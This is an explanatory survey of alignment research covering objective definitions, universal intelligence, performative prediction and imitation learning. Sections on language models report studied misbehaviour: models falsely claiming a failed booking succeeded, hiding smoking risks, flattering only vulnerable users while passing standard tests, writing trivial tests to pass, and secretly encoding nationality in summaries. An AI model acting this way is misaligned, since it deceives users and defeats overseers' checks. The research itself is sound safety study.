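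Hubinger's diagnosis is a reason to change the learning process directly. One proposal, which a commenter on *Confucianism in AI Alignment* attributes to Paul Christiano, is to search for patterns of activity inside a network that would lead to bad behaviour, even if nobody knows which inputs would produce those patterns. A developer could do this without changing the objective.

Part of the disagreement was about words. After the discussion, Wentworth added to his post that his opponents' definitions divided the problem reasonably, although he found the names misleading. His restated claim was that a good objective, no error in generalising to new cases, and complete optimisation together guarantee good behaviour. In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Ngo later proposed a test that classifies deception as Hubinger does. It counts competent but undesirable behaviour as an inner failure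 if that behaviour earns low reward under the original reward function.

Specialists still judge such cases inconsistently. Shah (2023), in *Pop quiz*, reports giving two scenarios to at least ten full-time alignment researchers. Most blamed the objective in the first scenario, but almost all blamed the learned system in the second, which was the same scenario with more information added. Shah concluded that sorting failures into these two categories is misguided.

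### How much each case counts

A definition that covers all data still has to specify how often each case occurs. Wentworth pointed out that training cases could make up 25 per cent of the infinite data or 98 per cent, and that the optimal system might depend on which. Hubinger replied that if every case has a right answer, a perfect system gets them all right, however common each one is.

Wentworth's counterexample, also in the discussion of his first post, is a system that predicts cancer from MRI scans. In a real dataset, probably no image occurs twice, so a system can be right about every one. In infinite data, identical images would come from patients with and without cancer, because a scan doesn't contain enough information to be certain.

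Suppose an image is equally common in training and deployment, but the patient has cancer 30 per cent of the time in training and 60 per cent of the time in deployment. If training cases make up 98 per cent of the combined data, the patient has cancer 30.6 per cent of the time, so answering "no cancer" gives the fewest errors. If they make up 25 per cent, the patient has cancer 52.5 per cent of the time, so the best answer is "cancer".

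This example involves concept shift. Under covariate shift, the mixture would not affect the best answer for that image. But Wentworth adds that real systems treat many different images alike. The best answer for such a group can depend on how common each of its images is, so covariate shift can matter too.

One way to settle the mixture of training and deployment cases is to count each case as often as the system meets it. A system that trained on 98 million scans and then read 2 million in use would be judged almost entirely on its training, and keeping it in use for longer could retroactively change which answers were best. Wentworth suggested evaluating on the deployment distribution alone, and Hubinger said he had deployment in mind for systems that act. Using deployment alone also settles the mixture, but for a predictor with no influence on its cases, it makes the widest standard the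 same as judging on the deployment distribution.

### Memorised answers and lucky records

A system meets only a finite number of cases over its whole life. Ngo objected that a system which had memorised the right answers to exactly those cases would count as perfect. He thought the definition should cover every case the system could meet. Hubinger preferred to limit it to inputs the system is actually given, because the set of possible inputs is harder to define. Another participant replied that this left the problem unsolved. Memorisation always achieves a perfect score, so if a system that only memorises can't be aligned, no objective can pass the test.

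If only actual behaviour matters, a lookup table that is right every time anyone uses it does no harm. The more serious problem is that a system can pass by luck. Suppose a controller runs a power station faultlessly for forty years but would have caused a meltdown in an earthquake, and no earthquake occurs. Its record is perfect, so we can call it unsafe only by counting a case that never happened.

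A game in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates the same point about good decisions. Someone lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for answering "yes" and loses it for answering "no". After twelve rounds any sensible player would keep saying "yes", but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the more intelligent answer because it is the most likely to succeed given what the player knows.

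### Cases without a right answer

An objective may also be undefined in parts of the true environment. Hubinger conceded that the original reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment starts to break down when it isn't.

Finnveden examines how well "best performance" can be defined for different tasks. In chess it is clear, because a program can check who won. For a system that imitates human labellers, it can mean giving the same answer the labeller would have. The hardest case is a language model such as GPT-3, which learned from internet text but can receive far more prompts than the internet contains. Most of those prompts have no real continuation to compare with the model's output, so defining the best one requires a hypothetical process that produces more text.

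Finnveden considers several ways to define the correct prediction. One is to ask how humans would continue the text if they became very good at predicting it, but this doesn't easily extend to systems far beyond human ability. Another starts with every way history could have gone since, say, the creation of the internet, with quantum events as the only source of chance. It keeps only the histories in which researchers in 2020 trained the same model on the same data, and averages over the text they held back in each one. Finnveden thinks this mostly works but worries that it is contrived. A developer also could not draw test cases from those other histories.

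### Weighing every possible environment

Legg and Hutter avoid the question of which environment is the true one by including all that a computer could simulate, in the sense that a program can calculate the probabilities of what happens. Their aim was to define machine intelligence, but the result is also a reference distribution over whole environments, with explicit weights. The universal intelligence of a policy π is

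Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ in which the total reward can never exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. In words, a policy's score is the sum of its expected rewards in all these environments, and each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million.

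Equal weights are impossible because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is preferable. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests reward the simpler answer, and so does Legg and Hutter's measure, on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the weights.

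The measure favours systems that do well in many environments. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A program that just records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats them, scores higher.

That ranking may be wrong for a developer with a particular use in mind. AIXI is the theoretical agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, but Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, points out that nobody would want to ride in a car it drove. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts with a good deal of knowledge about roads on Earth.

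### The choice of machine

The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a *universal Turing machine*, a theoretical computer that can run any program. They argue that the choice hardly matters. Any such machine can run another's programs using a translator of fixed length, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length in bits to any environment's complexity. They expect the translator to be short for reasonable machines.

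But a difference of only ten bits changes the weight by a factor of 1,024. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that this is tolerable for prediction, where switching machines changes the number of errors only by a constant. They prove that no similar guarantee holds for agents that act.

In one of their examples, the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. Some universal machine gives this environment a weight of 0.999, so every policy that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other policy scores below 0.001. Another universal machine gives most of the weight to the same environment with the two actions swapped, which reverses the ranking of the same policies.

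AIXI can fail in the same way if its designers choose an unfortunate machine. Leike and Hutter describe one that gives high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent deviates. AIXI then follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Experience can't correct the mistake, because this environment looks the same as an ordinary one until the agent deviates. Such an AIXI can score almost as badly as possible when judged using a different machine. Any policy that a computer can carry out, including "do nothing", gets almost the highest possible score under some machine.

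A system can score well by memorisation here too. Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure that discounts later rewards, so a table of AIXI's moves for a long enough initial period scores almost as well as AIXI. Unlike Ngo's memoriser, the table has to cover every history that could occur in that period, not just the one that does.

One could defend the measure by calling these machines unnatural, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. They describe Müller's 2010 attempt to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because no stable set of weights exists. We could instead require a short translator to and from some reference machine, but we would still have to choose the reference machine. This requirement might not exclude the bad machines either. If the threshold for "almost no reward" is 0.001, the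 bad machine needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

Adding exploration can help the agent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that one were real. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent whose average shortfall from the best achievable value shrinks to zero whichever machine its designers choose. But this agent has to take actions that it knows are probably very damaging or dangerous, and its shortfall can also shrink to zero because it has entered a trap where nothing it does matters any more. Exploration changes only the agent, so the universal intelligence score still depends on the machine.

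No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment. This is why Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, say that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward. A policy that is optimal in the true environment would need no weights over other environments, but Leike and Hutter note that finding it requires knowing the true environment in advance.

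## Judging as if the system had no influence on its inputs

Even a developer who knew the true environment would have to decide whether a system deserves credit for changing it. A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by understanding its readers better or by changing its readership, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes. A score based on accuracy rewards both methods. Krueger and colleagues consider the second a form of cheating in this case, because the developer wanted good predictions about the existing readers.

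Designers could penalize harmful changes, as the bank could penalize defaults, but someone would have to say which changes are harmful, and few people would trust a company to decide which political views its users should end up with. Some researchers therefore propose scoring a system as if its outputs had no effect on the people or conditions it later encounters. The system may still change its users, but its score doesn't reward changing them or keeping them the same, so it has no incentive to shield readers from a good argument that might change their minds.

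### Ten days of recommendations

Suppose a news site shows a reader one article a day for ten days. The reader has a 60 per cent chance of clicking on any local news article and a 50 per cent chance of clicking on the first celebrity scandal article. That first scandal article increases the reader's interest, so every later one has a 90 per cent chance of a click.

| Articles shown | Expected clicks | Expected clicks with interests unchanged |
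|---|---|---|
| Local news every day | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Scandals every day | 8.6 | 5.0 |

Counting actual clicks favours scandals, which get 0.5 clicks on the first day and 0.9 on each of the other nine. Local news scores higher if the reader's interests are held at their original level.

A developer might get the same result without changing the score, by training the system on one day's clicks at a time. Local news is more likely to be clicked on the first day, and a system trained this way gains nothing by giving up clicks today for more tomorrow. Researchers call such a system *myopic*. Krueger and colleagues tested how reliable this protection is.

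### Hidden incentives

In their terms, an incentive for some behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if not. The system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In the example, the incentive to show scandals is present but hidden from the myopic recommender.

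A system may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because it is too weak or has too little data, so its behaviour can give false reassurance. Krueger and colleagues therefore built two "unit tests", environments so simple that a system should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the first test, the system predicts two random numbers each round. Both come from bell curves centred on 0, so the best guess for each is 0. But if the guess for one is above 0.5, the other number will be 0 in the next round. If that other number normally has a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 increases the squared error by about 0.25 on average now and reduces it by 1 on average in the next round. The system fails the test if it makes such guesses.

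The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated. Here an agent plays against its own previous move, for these rewards:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects gets −1/2 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The developer wants an agent that considers only the current reward, so the agent should defect. Cooperating counts as a failure because it means giving up reward now to improve later conditions.

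Systems with ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way of tuning the training process. It trains many copies of a system at once and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The loss and the rewards stayed the same, but in large populations the systems often failed both tests. Replacing copies more often also led to more failures.

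Agents cooperated even when replacement happened after every round, which counts against the explanation that population-based training selects over a longer period than the systems themselves learn from. Suppose that five agents are cooperating and one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, the best result, so a copy of it replaces another agent. In the next round the original defector faces its own earlier defection and earns −1/2, less than the cooperators' 0. The copy falls behind in the same way soon afterwards, so defection doesn't take over.

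A learning method can reveal the incentive even without a population. *Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action. An agent that usually repeats its last move mostly gets −1/2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so the two estimates can end up about equal. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent kept cooperating around 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Agents mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. These runs used a special starting point, which included an invented memory of a defection that earned −1/2. Without that starting point, every agent learned to defect.

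Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called *context swapping*, in which several systems take turns in several copies of the environment. If a system makes a sacrifice to improve later conditions, the next system in that copy benefits instead. Context swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, although small populations with replacement after every round still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With swapping, no Q-learning agent cooperated most of the time.

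### The news recommender

The third experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users come back more often if the top article interests them, and their interest in its topic always grows. Every recommender therefore changes its users. The experiment measured whether population-based training makes the change larger.

Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner. The mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and their interests changed more overall. To separate these changes from the effect of faster learning, Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Above 60 per cent accuracy, recommenders with population-based training changed their users more than ordinary ones did, but at low accuracy they changed them less. This suggests that only fairly capable systems respond to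 the incentive to change users, so a developer who tests a weak version may see no problem.

Context swapping did not help here. It had little effect on the changes under population-based training, and it slowed learning when that training was not used. The copies of the environment start with the same users but diverge over time, so a recommender that moves between them is repeatedly shown to a different audience.

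### Scoring the answer nobody reads

A more direct approach is to change what the score measures. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. In a few randomly chosen cases, nobody sees the oracle's answer, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, people read the answer, but the oracle gets no reward. The oracle therefore does best by giving the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies because what happens after people read an answer has no effect on the reward.

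Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated forecasts of company profits that influence investors and customers. In the simulation, a company's profit is 70 per cent of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 without a forecast, the oracle learns to answer 6. Once that forecast is public, the company makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The performatively stable forecast, meaning the one that comes true when published, would be 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. However, 4.5 of that profit would result from publishing the forecast.

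The oracle learns only from the cases in which its answer stays hidden, and someone has to observe the outcomes in those cases. For example, if doctors ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must try the treatment when the answer is hidden from them. They also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world influenced by the second one's answer.

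### Removing one path of influence

For systems that act over many steps, ignoring every effect of an action would leave nothing to reward. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) exclude only effects that pass through a *delicate* part of the environment. They call a part delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs.

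In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing in the path. The agent could push them into the river. An agent that maximises ordinary reward pushes the person and takes the short way. A path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and calculates each action's reward as if the person stayed on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way, because it still responds to the situation as it is.

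Farquhar and colleagues then reran the 2020 news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate but their loyalty as a fair reward for good service. They scored each recommender as if users' interests had developed independently of its choices. Interests drifted less than under ordinary population-based training, and accuracy was similar. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually led to more of it.

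Some drift remained under every method, even with random recommendations, because the simulated users always become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommendations speed this up by showing them the same topics repeatedly. Removing the incentive to change people is therefore enough only if the side effects of serving them well are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this condition *stability* (unrelated to performative stability) and say it seems hard to prove. Their method also needs a simulator or extra assumptions, since experiments alone can't reveal path-specific effects that extend over several steps.

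### Penalising changes in preferences

A penalty on changes can also discourage side effects. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a model of users on past interactions and use it to predict how a new recommender would change their preferences. They score the recommended items by the preferences users have at that moment, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The training objective weights the three scores equally.

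The table gives the results for simulated users, with two systems that plan ahead and two that are myopic.

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, ordinary objective | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning, ordinary objective | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
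| Planning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the planning system achieved the highest engagement by moving users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. Measured by users' initial preferences, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The penalty made this value positive but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent. The penalised systems' higher total is not independent evidence that users were better off, because those systems were trained on that total.

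A real company can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a penalised planning system using only their learned model of users. Its true total was 15.52, almost as high. When they used the learned model to evaluate the ordinary planning system, they got a total of 8.91 instead of the true 6.33. This understated the problem but still ranked the ordinary system below the penalised one. They also designed the simulation to reward changing people's preferences, so the results don't show how often real recommenders do this.

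### Language models and their users

Developers increasingly train language models on user feedback, and the models can influence that feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users asked it to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error the users couldn't see. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another, users were considering doing something harmful, such as trying smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the risks.

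These behaviours can be hard to detect. Williams and colleagues simulated therapy conversations in which only 2 per cent of users gave good ratings to replies that encouraged harmful habits. The model learned to recognise those users from the information it had about them, and gave such replies only to them. On standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, which means telling people what they want to hear, it scored the same as before training.

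Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations but improved scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations often helped. In the booking task, however, filtering replaced lying with attempts to discourage users from taking the trip, which are harder to detect.

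The users in these experiments were language models. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), which also optimises models for simulated audiences, notes that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the problem.

There is also some evidence from real users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading ChatGPT model, that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. The model became noticeably sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update. The company thought several changes had probably combined to cause the problem. It said they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The episode establishes that ratings can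 reward flattery, but not that the model had learned to change its users.

A model's audience can also affect what it learns. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of identical models on synthetic feedback. One copy's audience was 90 per cent Democratic and the other's was 90 per cent Republican. The copies' answers then differed on 12 to 41 per cent of new survey questions on which the parties disagree, depending on the type of model. Random variation in training may explain part of this, but in every run the average difference was in the expected political direction.

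The 90/10 split is deliberately extreme, but Törnberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's political party predicted which AI system they chose. A model could therefore attract users mostly from one side and then learn from their feedback. Pooling feedback from all users breaks this loop, much as context swapping is meant to do. In a test on one small model, with a single run per condition, full pooling reduced disagreement between the copies from 31.9 to 3.8 per cent.

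### Rewarding each step separately

Sycophancy takes only one reply, but some ways of gaming a reward take several steps, with early actions setting up later ones. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method to prevent multi-step gaming. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's approval. The overseer must judge how useful the action looks for the future without seeing what it leads to. On the news site, an editor could rate each recommendation before anyone knew how it had affected later clicks.

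Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval of its current action.

The MONA paper tested the method on language models in two tasks. In the first, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. With MONA, the model received a lower measured reward but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

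In the second task, a model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided on each loan from its summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right decision. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When trained with MONA, it did about as well as is possible without using nationality.

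Farquhar and colleagues made approval depend on outcomes by replacing the overseer's judgement with the result of passing each summary to a fixed copy of the decision-making model. This caused the summaries to encode nationality again. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes the limiting case, in which approval depends so heavily on outcomes that the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

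MONA would probably not have prevented most of the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found, because a single misleading reply was often enough to win a good rating. MONA can also prevent a system from learning good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand, so Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They developed it for future systems whose misbehaviour people may not be able to detect.

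### What counts as no influence

Anyone who wants to remove a system's influence has to say what would have happened without it. In the ten-day example, suppose friends would have got the reader interested in scandals after day five anyway. If the developer holds the reader's interests at their initial level, the best plan is still local news every day. If the developer instead uses the interests the reader would have developed without the site, the best plan is local news for five days and then scandals for five, which scores 7.5. Neither method gives the site credit for influencing the reader.

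*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of deciding which preferences should count, and finds problems with all of them. One of its examples is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe in them. If his preferences at each moment count, a system that plans far enough ahead will convert him, because one bad rating now leads to many good ones later. If only his initial preferences count, the system will leave him alone. But if he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system starts, it will keep him believing in them, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind.

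Scoring a system by a person's initial preferences can even reward it for changing them. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there even though he is unhappy.

Myopic training removes the need to choose a baseline, but a short horizon can reward harmful influence. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes readers distrust the site later, so a myopic recommender will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Carroll and colleagues mention that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

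### When influence is the point

Some systems are useful only because they change what happens. When the collision alarm works, for example, the driver avoids the crash and the warning turns out false. Scoring the alarm on what would have happened if nobody had heard the warning solves this problem, because the alarm gets credit for every crash it correctly predicted. But collecting such data by Armstrong and O'Rourke's method would mean silencing the alarm before some real crashes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which the system's answers go unread only in the world model it uses for planning. Every driver can then be warned, but the alarm's accuracy depends on that model.

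People can also misuse a forecast of what would happen if nobody saw it. Krueger and colleagues recall a model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma, because those patients had been receiving more aggressive care. If doctors never saw the forecast, they would continue that care and the forecast would be right. A doctor who took it as a reason to treat these patients less aggressively could put them in danger. To choose a treatment, the doctor needs a forecast of what would happen under each option.

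The objection is stronger for systems that are meant to change people. A tutoring program scored as if its lessons had no effect on pupils would get no credit for teaching them anything. A path-specific objective can fix this by counting gains in algebra but not changes in political opinion. But the developer then has to decide, at least roughly, which changes are legitimate, and avoiding such judgements was one of the standard's main attractions.

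Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this decision. It allows a system to influence someone only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. A maths lesson might pass, since people who have learned algebra rarely regret it. But the more those possible preferences conflict, the less the rule allows, and in Bob's case the system must do nothing.

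## Does accuracy on given data carry over to a system's own actions?

The choice between given and induced data matters much only if some systems do well on one but not the other. Imitation is a good test case because the right answer in each situation is whatever an expert would do. That answer doesn't depend on the system, so only the situations can differ between the two kinds of data.

In *behaviour cloning*, a developer records an expert at work and trains a system to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. If the expert is a driver, the state might be the view of the road and the action a turn of the wheel. The system's held-out error is how often its prediction differs from the expert's action in recorded states left out of training.

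Once the clone drives, its own actions determine which states come next. If it drifts towards the edge of the road, it reaches a state that is absent from a good driver's demonstrations, so it has no example of how to steer back. Its next action is then more likely to be wrong too. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a clone that learns to stop at traffic lights. Drivers who are braking usually keep braking, so the clone can predict most recorded actions by repeating the previous one. When it brakes by mistake, it goes on braking. In both examples, the clone's own actions change the distribution of states it encounters from the one it was trained on, which is called covariate shift.

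### How errors compound

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the clone's error rate in the expert's states is ε. If the expert never acts at random, the two pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is at most the sum of the error rates at each step, which is Tε. From then on the clone can lose at most 1 per step, for at most T steps. Its total cost therefore exceeds the expert's by at most

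Tε × T = T²ε.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that this bound is tight, because in some tasks the extra cost grows with the square of the length. They also prove a bound based on ε′, the clone's error rate in the states it reaches by itself.

Suppose that one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. We can start with a run in which the expert takes every step, then hand the steps to the clone one at a time, beginning with the first. Each change replaces one of the expert's actions in a state that the clone reached by itself, and it adds at most u if the clone disagrees with the expert there and nothing otherwise. After T changes the clone takes every step, and the extra cost is at most uTε′. If the only cost is the wrong step itself, u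 is 1 and the bound is Tε′, but u can be as large as T if a single mistake can spoil the rest of the run even for the expert.

Spencer and colleagues restate the T²ε theorem with ε as the error rate in the clone's own states. This seems to be a misprint, since Ross and colleagues' theorem uses the expert's states.

In a task of 100 steps, the effect of a 1 per cent error rate depends on whether the clone recovers from its mistakes. If it never recovers from the first one, the chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − 0.99^t, which adds up to about 37 wrong steps on average. If something corrects each mistake at once, the average is 1. In an example by Kääriäinen, which Ross and colleagues cite, each error switches a series of predictions from right to wrong or back again, and about 29 of the 100 are wrong.

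The effect of length is easier to see at a lower error rate. At 0.1 per cent, a clone that never recovers from a mistake takes about 5 wrong steps in a run of 100 steps and about 19 in a run of 200, so doubling the length almost quadruples the number of wrong steps.

The clone with 37 wrong steps has an error rate of 1 per cent in the expert's states and 37 per cent in its own. Its held-out error is the same as that of the clone whose mistakes are always corrected, so a developer who sees only held-out error can't tell the two apart.

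### Asking the expert about the clone's mistakes

Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, which works as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a system on those states and actions.
2. Let the system do the task, and record the states it reaches. In early rounds the expert can take some of the steps, so that a poor system doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never reach.
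3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples, and train a new system on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the system that does best in validation.

For the driving clone, the second round adds views from the edge of the road, together with the expert's advice to steer back.

If the loss is strongly convex, retraining on everything collected so far is a no-regret algorithm, so the systems' average loss ends up close to that of the best single system in hindsight. Each system's loss is measured on the states it reached itself, so at least one system must do well in its own states. The number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to T. Farina and Perdomo use the same reasoning for their stable mixtures.

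However, the model that is "best in hindsight" may not be very good. If no available model can match the expert in all the states that the process collects, a model trained with DAgger can't either. DAgger also needs an expert who can say what to do in states that the learner got into. Spencer and colleagues point out that this is hard for people, who would have to give quick steering commands while the car doesn't respond to them.

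### When plain cloning is enough

Cloning often works well in practice, and Spencer and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three regimes.

In the easy regime, the model can express the expert's policy exactly. With enough data its error rate falls to zero, so no errors are left to compound. Shimodaira's result on importance weighting also assumes that the model can express its target exactly.

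In the hard regime, the model can't match the expert, and it reaches some states that the expert never visits. No amount of recorded expert data shows how to recover from those states, so the developer needs an expert to consult.

Spencer and colleagues call the case between these the Goldilocks regime. The model still can't match the expert, but the expert sometimes visits every state that the clone reaches. If no state is more than C times as common for the clone as for the expert, the clone's error rate in its own states is at most Cε, and its extra cost is at most uTCε. With 100 steps, an error rate of 1 per cent, u = 1 and C = 5, that is 5 instead of 37. They propose methods that use a simulator to find out which states the clone reaches, then adjust the training on the recorded examples accordingly. Under certain assumptions, these methods remove the factor C without querying the expert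 again.

They found that plain cloning solved the standard imitation benchmarks of the time, provided the model was flexible enough. They concluded that the benchmarks were too easy, which weakens this result as evidence against compounding errors. They also cite several self-driving projects in which clones latched on to their previous actions, but they only speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in real applications.

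Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a more general reason for optimism. Their simplest result assumes that the expert never acts at random, that the model can express the expert's policy and uses the same parameters at every step, and that the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R however long the run is. The model is trained to minimise the *log loss*, which is larger when the model gives the expert's action a lower probability. Its reward then falls short of the expert's by at most a constant times R log(N)/n, regardless of the length of the runs, where N is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs.

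The reason is easiest to see if the candidates, like the expert, don't act at random. If a candidate departs from the expert at least once in a fraction δ of runs, it will match all n recorded runs with probability (1 − δ)^n. With 1,000 candidates and 1,000 recorded runs, we can be 95 per cent sure that any candidate matching every recorded run departs from the expert in less than 1 per cent of runs in general. This holds however many steps a run has.

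This doesn't contradict the T²ε bound, which holds the error rate per step fixed as runs get longer. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of runs fixed, and longer runs give more chances to catch a bad candidate. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, the shortfall in their result grows in proportion to the length of the run, not its square. The shortfall does grow with the square if the model has separate parameters for each step. It can also do so if the expert acts at random, unless mistakes are easy to recover from.

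In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the clones worse relative to the expert. They also proved that consulting the expert, as DAgger does, can't improve on cloning in general under these conditions. But their main results assume that the model can match the expert, which fails in two of the three regimes.

### Language models and their own text

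A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token depends on those before it. Developers often train a smaller student model on text written by a stronger teacher. This is behaviour cloning, usually called supervised fine-tuning by practitioners. The student continues the teacher's text in training but its own text in use, a mismatch researchers call *exposure bias*.

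*On-policy distillation* removes the mismatch by training the student on text that the student itself generates. The teacher supplies the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens, and training makes the student more likely to choose tokens to which the teacher gives high probability.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts DAgger for agents that fix software by searching files, editing code and running tests over many turns. The table compares training methods by whose states and actions they use. The last two columns give the percentage of tasks that students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

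| Method | States | Actions | Weight of each example | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Teacher's | Teacher's | Equal | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student's | Student's | How much better than average the result was | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student's | How much likelier the teacher was to act this way | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| DAgger | Mixed turn by turn | Teacher's | Equal | 27.3 | 29.8 |
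| Student starts, teacher finishes | Mixed | Teacher's | Equal | 24.5 | 27.3 |

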